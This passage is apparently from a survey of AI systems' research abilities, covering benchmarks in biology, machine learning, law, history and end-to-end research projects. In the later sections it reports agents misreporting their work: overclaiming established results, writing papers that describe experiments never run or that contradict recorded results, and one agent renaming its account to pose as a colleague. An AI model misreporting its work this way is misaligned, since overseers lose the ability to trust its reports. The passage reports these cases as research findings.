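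A model's score also depends on whether it gets credit for a plan that is nearly right. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to plan how to build 50 plasmids, which are rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Software simulated each plan, and an agent passed only if the result was exactly the right plasmid. GPT-6 Astra did best, but passed only 27% of the time. Developers could also use simulators like this to train models.

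Many of the failed plans were mostly correct. An agent might choose two short pieces of DNA that would each work alone but not as a pair. If a plan required ten independent decisions and the agent got each one right 88% of the time, the plan would succeed about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). Human scientists often make such mistakes too, and may not discover them for weeks. An agent with a simulator can try again, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts.

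AI can help novices write a laboratory protocol, but someone still has to carry it out. In one UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts with access to AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps novices do the laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the main laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

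Chance could easily explain that difference. Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025. The trial is also better evidence about novices than about scholars, since experienced scientists already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

### Choosing what to test

BenchBench-Cloning also included 15 tasks in which the agent received a scientific question and had to decide which pieces of DNA to build. One task concerned cases where the machinery that builds proteins seems to continue past a stop signal in the genetic instructions. The machinery may have read straight through the signal, or it may have stopped and started again. Eight systems submitted 39 designs, and 38 of these got four of the five necessary pieces of DNA right. None included the fifth, a control needed to tell the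 two possibilities apart.

This is like growing seedlings under identical lamps without controlling the temperature. Several systems mentioned a possible restart in their written answers but didn't include the test for it that the experiment needed. GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake on another task, which required the smallest set of constructs that would settle a question. It built eight in every attempt, although four were enough. All six systems from other companies, including some with much lower overall scores, passed this task at least three times out of five.

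*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests experimental design in machine learning, where the experiments run on computers. Its benchmark, SCOPE, draws on 300 papers in 19 areas of machine learning, so it doesn't test other disciplines. A model receives a paper's research problem and proposed method and plans the experiments. Another model then compares the plan with the paper's own experiments and gives it up to 30 points. The average score was 14.81, and the best was 18.62, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

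The models were better at planning the overall structure of experiments than at choosing datasets, measures and methods to compare against. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.62 out of 5 for proposing further analyses but only 2.01 for its choice of datasets. Machine-learning papers tend to contain the same kinds of experiment, such as removing one component at a time to see whether it matters, so a model can do well by following the usual pattern. Choosing a suitable dataset requires knowledge of the specific problem, as did the missing control in the cloning task.

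In SCOPE, searching the web didn't help most models, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.22 to 16.77 when it could search. But SCOPE treats the published experiments as the right answer, so a different plan that was just as good could lose points. GPT-5.2 was also both the judge and one of the models tested. The models are at least a year old, so SCOPE is better evidence of what used to be difficult than of what frontier models can do now.

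### Revising after the result

In the botanist's case, revising the explanation seems easy, because there are only two possibilities and one result. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version. They simulated networks of 20 invented genes and put one hidden fault in each network. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene's activity and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose a repair.

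At medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 networks, but Opus found the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. An agent can repair a network without finding the fault because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another. Similarly, the botanist could get shorter seedlings by switching the red lamps off for part of the day, without learning whether colour or warmth had made them tall.

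The agents usually collected useful evidence but still failed to identify the right fault. In networks where experiments could separate the true fault from another plausible one, 24.1% of the experiments they chose did so, compared with 19.2% for random choices, which is a weak preference for informative experiments. The agent carried out at least one informative experiment in 91% of these runs, but named the right fault in only 30% of the runs where it did.

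To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the complete record of an earlier investigation. When the record stated the result that each of two possible faults would produce in every experiment, the models drew the right conclusion 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to predict those results themselves, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. The models could compare a prediction with a result, but they often got the prediction wrong. Poor prediction therefore limits both how well they choose experiments and how much they learn from them.

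Agents that both raised and lowered the faulty gene's activity identified the gene 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed its activity in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the cause clearer, or agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. The study's networks are artificial, and biologists might struggle with them too. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which is several generations behind the current frontier.

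An earlier and much larger study found similar problems in weaker models. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times on tasks ranging from molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a belief in only 26% of them.

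Agents should not be expected to revise their first hypothesis in every run, because a run may produce nothing that contradicts it. They ignored results most often in routine workflows (82%), where this may do little harm, and less often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study, did the labelling. The agents performed about equally well with either of two simple harnesses, which suggests that better reasoning would have to come from better models.

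Igoe and colleagues found that models given new evidence usually changed their probabilities in the right direction but by too much. The order in which the evidence arrived affected their answers, though it shouldn't have. The models also gave too little weight to results from drugs that work the same way as the drug in question. Biologists consider such results highly relevant.

### Results from real laboratories

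*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a search for a cheaper chemical mixture for making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40% below the best earlier result. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% increase in the amount of protein produced.

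The GPT-5 project is good evidence that a model can choose useful experiments when the goal is to improve a single number and tests are cheap. It is weaker evidence of scientific understanding, because GPT-5 only had to find a mixture that worked, which it could do without knowing exactly why, much like the agents that repaired gene networks. A human team or a standard optimisation program might also have done well with the same robots and 36,000 attempts. The project involved only one protein, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the protocols.

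OpenAI later had GPT-6.2 design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, including some involved in disease, as described in its *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35, or about 11%, attached to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Specialised biology models worked out the chemical sequences for these shapes and helped choose which ones to test.

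An 11% success rate can be good enough for a designer, though it would be poor for a forecaster. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one success. Calibration matters less here because the laboratory can test the whole batch. But the rate varied widely between targets, from 18 successes for one to a single success for another, so a batch of 20 would often fail on the harder targets. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but OpenAI points out that these depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing.

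Some scientists suspect that such results partly reproduce proteins from the training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises an article in *Nature*. If so, the results are weaker evidence that general training has taught the model biology. GPT-6 did better when it started from known proteins. About 70% of its redesigned versions of six small antibodies still attached to their target, compared with 13% of the proteins whose sequences it wrote for three entirely new shapes. Memorisation could explain the gap, but changing a working protein is also easier than inventing one. OpenAI also reports some evidence against memorisation, since the model wrote two very different sequences for the same new shape and both showed signs of attaching.

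What a model had already seen is even harder to determine for a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual examples of a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers had not determined what the system does, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

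Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work, drafts of which he had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes but did not publish the exact instructions.

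If the agents found the pattern independently, they did in a day what had taken a specialist much longer, which would be strong evidence that they match specialists at this kind of search. The result is much less impressive if Mestre's work reached them through training or instructions. Either way, they did only part of a biologist's job, because they noticed something worth investigating but Anthropic's scientists still have to find out what it does through slow laboratory experiments.

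## Theory and interpretation in the social sciences and humanities

Much scholarship in the humanities, and some in the social sciences, consists of interpretation, such as explaining why people acted as they did or how a law applies to a new case. Historians can't rerun a riot to test an explanation of what caused it, as biologists can test a prediction in the laboratory. Experts can usually recognise a bad interpretation, but there is often no answer key for identifying the best one. Researchers who want to compare AI with scholars in these fields therefore depend mostly on other scholars' opinions.

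### Why these fields are hard to score

Those opinions differ a lot. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports a test in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades correlated at 0.58 with the others', where 1 is perfect agreement. In Germany, the same law exam can receive grades several points apart on an 18-point scale. Better scoring guides would probably remove only some of this disagreement, because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer.

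Natural scientists disagree too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of human reviewers of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals overlapped in only 3.4% of their criticisms. But later experiments settle many scientific disputes, whereas historians still argue about the causes of the First World War. Some social science does have answers that can be checked. Economic theorists, for example, prove theorems, so Toda could test whether AI systems found known errors in their papers.

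AI may also lack access to the evidence. A historian may need letters that nobody has scanned, and an anthropologist may spend a year in a village. Most benchmarks consist of questions that someone can answer at a desk, so they leave out a large part of the job.

Using a model as the judge is cheap but risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marking of AI answers to a Polish legal exam with a human committee's. The two gave similar scores for style, but GPT-4o overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. Newer models may well be better markers, but this kind of mistake is worrying in fields where a weak argument can be very well written.

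### How blind comparison works

The usual solution is a blind paired comparison. A judge reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one from a person and one from an AI system, and picks the better answer. The system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Nobody has to write an answer key, and judges don't have to agree on what deserves a 7 out of 10.

Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues used this method in contract law in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026). Sixteen US professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, answered them, and then judged 2,918 pairs of answers. They preferred the AI answers in 75.3% of the comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure (Stanford University,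 *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, 2026), so the professors weren't just preferring longer answers.

A win rate of 50% would have meant parity with these 16 professors on these questions. It would not have meant parity with law professors in general, because the result depends on who takes part. If each person appears in the same number of comparisons, the overall win rate is the average of the system's win rates against the individuals:

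*W* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*.

Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* gives individual professors' win rates against the AI systems, which ranged from about 3% to 51%. The same AI answers would have roughly tied with those of professors as good as the best one, and would have won about 97% of the time against those of professors like the weakest. The AI systems clearly beat the typical contracts professor at this task, but nobody knows how they would do against the leading authority on each question.

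Disagreement among judges also affects the win rate. Suppose the AI answer is the one most experts would prefer in a share *s* of the pairs, and each judge picks the answer most experts would prefer with probability *q*. Then

win rate = *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.8, a system that gave the better answer every time would still win only 80% of its comparisons, and a win rate of 75% would mean it gave the better answer about 92% of the time. If *q* is 0.5, the judges are in effect guessing, and every system scores 50% regardless of quality. A result of 50% can therefore mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judges can't tell which is better. Researchers can distinguish these cases by giving the same pair to several judges. Two independent judges agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 68% when *q* is 0.8 and 50% when they are guessing.

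This calculation assumes that the experts share a standard. If half the judges are historians who want statistics and the other half want close reading of diaries, a system that always supplies statistics might win 50% of the time, though neither group would consider it the equal of a human scholar. "Exceeds experts" would then mean only that the system pleased more of the judges on that particular panel. The professors in the contracts study were not split in this way. Each preferred the AI answers more often than not, the least enthusiastic 56% of the time.

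Judges may also guess which text came from AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on this problem, cites a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, only slightly better than chance. But in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a test on Indian law exams, the style of the AI scripts often made graders suspicious. A grader who dislikes AI may then mark such a script down, and the comparison is no longer really blind.

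### Building theories about inequality

Most comparisons measure only what judges think of a text. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues also checked predictions against data in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (September 2026). They compared 25 AI systems with 73 human scientists, of whom 13 were professors, mostly in psychology and organisational behaviour, and 60 were doctoral students at leading universities. Seventeen of the scientists had published on racial or gender inequality. The AI systems, none of which could search the web, were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and four other model families, and included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

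The theories concerned academic writing about inequality. Li and colleagues collected tens of thousands of papers from 2005 to 2021 and used statistical models to find which of 13 features best predicted whether a paper discussed racial inequality. They then did the same for gender inequality. The features included the paper's broad discipline, the estimated share of women among its authors and the amount of recent news coverage of inequality.

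Participants saw the list of features but not the results. For each topic, they chose the five features they expected to be most predictive and said whether each would make a paper more or less likely to discuss inequality. They also chose three interactions, meaning features that matter in combination, from 78 possible pairs. They wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew a diagram of the causes. Finally, they saw the results and could revise their theories.

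The accuracy score for single features works out as

(correct features with the right direction − correct features with the wrong direction) / 5.

For interactions, the divisor is 3. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and random choices average 0. Li and colleagues calculated each group's average individual score and the score of a pooled prediction that averaged everyone's choices.

| Prediction accuracy | Average human | Average AI system | Humans pooled | AI systems pooled |
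|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the AI systems did at least about as well as the people on every task. They had a small but statistically significant lead on single features for gender and a large lead on interactions for race. On interactions for gender, neither group did better than chance. However, the 17 people who had published on inequality averaged 0.118 on that task, and their pooled prediction was significantly better than the AI systems'. Specialists may still know something useful about the hardest cases, but this is one result among many comparisons. On interactions for race, the same specialists averaged about half the AI score.

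Pooling predictions helped the human scientists more than the AI systems. Averaging cancels out many mistakes when they differ, and the human predictions were on average 86% more varied. On single features for race, pooling turned a tie into a significant human lead, which also appeared when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. Part of this contrast arose because 14 of the 25 AI systems were versions of Claude or ChatGPT, while the people came from many disciplines. But a university that relied on AI would probably also use only a few models, so the lack of variety could be a problem in practice.

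People and AI systems also tended to overlook some of the same predictors. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the strongest predictors of whether the paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. Only six chose the share of Asian authors, which was also among the strongest predictors of whether a paper discussed gender.

Two professors then rated samples of 160 and 80 theories for clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had seen the results. GPT-5.5 rated all 784, and its ratings correlated closely with the professors' (0.82). The AI theories received higher ratings than those by doctoral students, professors or specialists in inequality.

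The AI theories were also much more elaborate. Before seeing the results, the AI systems wrote about 270 to 300 words per theory, compared with 120 to 130 for the people, and their diagrams typically contained about five unobserved causes rather than two. GPT-5.5 tended to rate longer theories and those with more causal paths higher, but more complex theories did not make more accurate predictions. Length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in ratings, because GPT-5.5 still rated the AI theories about two points higher on a ten-point scale after a statistical adjustment for word count.

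The AI systems' theories had substance, since their predictions were about as accurate as the human ones or better. But the ratings exaggerated the AI systems' advantage. For example, the average person and the average AI system predicted almost equally well on single features for race. Most of the humanities have nothing like the accuracy score, so a committee judging these theories there would have only its impression of their quality.

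The AI systems also changed their theories about 42% more than people did, as measured by how far the meaning of the text shifted. People sensibly made larger changes when their predictions had been worse, but the AI systems made changes of about the same size whether their predictions had been right or wrong.

The comparison is narrow. Participants chose from a fixed list of features and predicted correlations, whereas a social scientist normally has to decide what to measure. Only six of the 60 doctoral students had published on inequality, and many were in fields such as operations management and computing. The scientists spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey and earned co-authorship for taking part, but nothing extra for accuracy. The study is good evidence that AI matches capable researchers who spend a few hours on a topic, but it doesn't show how AI compares with someone who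 has studied that topic for ten years.

### Predicting social experiments

Experiments on human behaviour are a cleaner test of prediction because their results don't depend on a judge's taste. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in a wide range of social-science experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the predictions can't all have come from memorised results.

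Models did better here than on the natural-science experiments in SciPredict, where they did only about as well as experts. But the scoring was different, and predicting which of two messages will persuade more people is easier than predicting an exact measurement. The same review cites work on economic field experiments in which models had blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. Those subjects are central to much of social science, so a high average score could hide failures on questions where a sociologist would want help.

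### History and philosophy

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the imperial examinations that China used to select officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions, with an average of 27 scoring criteria each. Some questions ask for the meaning of a term or an account of the facts, and others require historical reasoning. The rest ask for an essay in the style of an examination candidate, which must avoid the characters that were taboo for candidates.

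Excluding the essays, the best model was Qwen3-235B, with 28.1 points out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 14.1. These scores are low, but even a good historian might not satisfy all 27 criteria, so Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Historians who could consult reference works were far better than the best models at explaining terms and setting out facts, but the best models were competitive with them in historical reasoning and the candidates' essays.

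This result is surprising, since one might expect machines to be good at facts and people to be good at argument. But the models' arguments had weaknesses too. Most models met only 2% to 12% of the criteria for bringing together different viewpoints, and none met more than about 23%. They also missed changes in a term's meaning between periods, which can ruin an argument that otherwise reads well.

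The models had no access to a library in the main test, so comparing them with historians who did was somewhat unfair. But when Gao and colleagues supplied documents from a search system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 15.9, compared with 26.0 when they gave it a professional-style prompt instead. They attribute the lower score to a shortage of good material about ancient history in the collections the system searched. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and stronger ones could probably make better use of poor material, but they still couldn't read documents that nobody has digitised.

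Gao and colleagues also discarded questions that were too subjective or contested to have stable marking criteria. They used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to mark the answers after finding a correlation of 0.77 between its marks and historians' marks. The test is a reasonable measure of how well models know established scholarship on one subject, but it provides little evidence about whether they can improve on that scholarship.

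In philosophy, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, interviewing them every year and asking them to rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions. In the interviews, they said AI was competent at formal logic and reproducing knowledge but lacked originality. Yet in the blind ratings, they gave the AI answers an average of 3.8 for originality and the human answers 3.6.

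With so few raters, a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. But if AI answers were as unoriginal as the participants believed, the human answers should have scored clearly higher. In the interviews, the participants may have been judging AI by its reputation. Originality in a short answer may also have little to do with originality in philosophy, where a new idea has to survive years of objections.

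### Weaker, or only less measured?

These results are compatible with two different views. The first is that AI is weaker in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics, and that short tests hide the weakness because judges read a few paragraphs, don't check the sources and reward fluent prose. The elaborate theories in the inequality study and the factual errors about imperial China fit this view. A scholarly book also has to contain something that specialists didn't already know, and none of these studies tested that.

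The other view is that AI is no weaker in these fields and that researchers have measured it less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI has affected the social sciences more slowly, and that benchmarks capture progress there less well. Language models' training also rewards something close to arguing in prose. Law professors, social scientists and philosophers who judged answers blind rated AI's answers at least as highly as people's.

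For short pieces of writing, the second view fits the evidence better. The contracts professors preferred the AI answers even when the answers were matched for length, and in the inequality study the AI systems predicted well and wrote impressively. There is hardly any evidence on whether AI can do work that depends on archives, fieldwork or years of thought, and good short answers are weak grounds for assuming that it can.

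Essay prizes could provide some evidence if the judges didn't know who had written each entry. Fiction prizes may already have produced such cases, although writing a story isn't scholarship. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) reports that judges chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), a critic who accused one winner of using AI writes that detection software classed the story as entirely AI-written. The organisers replied that every shortlisted writer had said they used no AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* describes a similar dispute over the Caine Prize in October, in which the organisers are still investigating and the writer's agency maintains that the work is his own.

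Even if a winning entry were acknowledged to be AI-written, it would be hard to interpret without knowing how many AI entries had lost, as with the famous problems that AI has solved in mathematics. The *AI Philosophy Competition* avoids disputes about authorship because its essays must be primarily AI-generated and entrants must explain how they produced them. Its judges include prominent philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January. But it has no human entries, so it can show how good the best AI essays are but not whether philosophers write better ones.

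In a more informative contest, specialists would judge a mix of essays by AI and by established scholars twice, first after a quick reading and again after a week with the sources. If AI is winning on fluency, its win rate should fall once the judges have checked the footnotes and compared the arguments with earlier work, but the rate should hold up if its essays are as good as the scholars'.

Historians could also use the inequality study's method to test interpretations against evidence that nobody has read yet. Suppose historians disagree about whether the price of bread or a new tax caused a riot. Before an archive opens a box of letters from local magistrates, historians and AI systems could each write down which complaints they expect to find in the letters.

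## Carrying out a whole research project

A historian who correctly predicts what is in a box of letters still has to read them, decide what they mean and write something that other historians accept. Each stage of a research project depends on the ones before it, so an AI system can do well at every stage and still rarely produce a sound result.

### How failures add up

Suppose a project has five stages: choosing a question, designing a study, collecting data, analysing them and writing up. If any failure sinks the project and the failures are independent, its chance of success is

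*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If a project has five stages and each succeeds 90% of the time, only 59% of projects succeed. At 98% per stage, 90% do. The chance of success falls as steps are added, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake (0.99⁶⁹).

Failures are rarely independent, though. A confusing dataset may cause trouble at every stage, concentrating the failures in the same few projects. If all five stages always succeeded or failed together, 90% of projects would succeed rather than 59%.

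People and agents also correct mistakes. If a reviewer repairs a share *c* of the failures at each stage, each stage's success rate rises from *p* to *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). A reviewer who repairs four out of five failures raises the success rate of each stage from 90% to 98%, and that of the whole project from 59% to 90%.

Repeated attempts help most when a check follows each stage. With two attempts per stage and a check that always identifies a good result, 95% of projects succeed. With two attempts at the whole project and a check only at the end, 83% succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task by having a model answer each step several times and taking a vote. But voting fails if most of the answers contain the same mistake. In *LEAD* (2026), voting worked on a puzzle with uniformly easy steps but failed on one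 where a few steps were much harder. Research probably resembles the second puzzle, because a few decisions can determine whether months of work are worthwhile.

Agents are not yet good at catching their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. At that recovery rate, the five-stage project would succeed about 70% of the time. One wrong step also made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software agents recovered more often because a crash shows that something is wrong, while a badly argued chapter gives no such signal.

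AI agents often fail to act on evidence that they have made a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by older systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another failed run Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

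*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that asking a model to correct its own work without outside information doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. A separate checker does better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to choose the best of several attempts, which raised success on computer-terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, but on bioinformatics analyses only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

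### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, unaided, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents would complete five of the shorter tasks in a row, with no retries or help, about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). But success rates don't seem to fall this quickly on the longer tasks. If a six-hour task were equivalent to two independent three-hour tasks, agents would complete about 21% of them (0.46²), but OpenAI reports 35%. Agents probably recover from some mistakes. Researchers may also hand over the long tasks that suit agents best. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026),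 the company acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement since March.

Success rates vary widely within this one field. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code that serves models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader kinds of work: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

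An agent would complete a project that needed one monitoring task, one launch and one piece of serving code unaided about 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 9%, whereas doubling the success rate on serving code would raise it to 14%. So even in the field that AI developers know best, an agent's best skill is a poor guide to whether it can finish a project.

At present, AI often needs human help to complete longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this figure may be inaccurate. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its researchers would have finished the same tasks in the expected time, so there is no human baseline for comparison.

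### From a question to a finished paper

AI scored far below people on earlier tests of complete research tasks. In Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, the best AI score on PaperArena, where agents answer questions by working through scientific papers, is 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. That score is from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about today's gap. Frontier models also scored below 20% at replicating whole astrophysics papers. People find replication hard too. On a subset of PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, people scored 41% and the best agent of early 2025 scored 27%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

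Some of these results have since improved a lot. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics analyses, the AI Index reports a score of about 17% for frontier models, while Rahman and colleagues' agents averaged about 50% before any help from the checker. The scoring rules may differ, but a real improvement seems likely. Replicating a full paper remains difficult. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that no agent tested on PRBench reproduced a physics paper from start to finish.

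*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' earlier mistakes harm their later work. It gave agents a seven-stage project, from literature review to write-up, based on a published paper about decoding movement from brain recordings. Each agent built on its own earlier work in end-to-end runs, but began every stage with material from the published paper in stage-by-stage runs.

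| Score out of 100 | End to end | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.2 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 71.7 |

All three did much better when they didn't have to build on their own earlier errors. Some of the gain may come from hints, because an agent can also learn what worked from a published experiment plan. GPT-6 Astra, which Jiang and colleagues tested only end to end, scored 70.6, about as high as the older models did with help from the paper.

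The agents also overestimated their progress. The project required them to establish ten claims. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight in the first run, but an AI judge confirmed only three for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for GPT-6 Astra. Harnesses built for research didn't reliably improve the results. Jiang and colleagues tried only two projects.

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to contain. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because a paper didn't match its code, contradicted the recorded results or described work that the agent had never done. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's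 15 papers passed the check, as did 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but six of the nine agents had no paper that passed.

A score of zero makes the best agents look worse than they are. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each project, but a paper had to meet all of them to pass. If an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions, only about 3% of its papers would pass. Some conditions concerned record-keeping, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientists' success conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of the 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. No human team attempted the same follow-ups.

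*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, computing power and $3,000 of model use per paper. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. But human experts from the original research teams scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

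The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests, often on artificial data. One agent failed to build a detector for changes in data, concluded that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper saying so. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

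Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that the team's leaders are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Even so, both studies found that agents often recognise that their work falls short and write it up anyway.

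### The abilities that experts found missing

The experts AISI interviewed around 2025 thought AI fell short in original insight, reliability, adapting to a job, long tasks, messy environments and work that is hard to verify. Results from 2026 support some of these criticisms better than others.

Most of the experts thought models failed to produce original insights of scientific value. That view is now too sweeping, because AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but most new ideas in AI research still seem to come from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring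 still credited people with all the ideas they named. People may underrate a tool's contribution to their own ideas.

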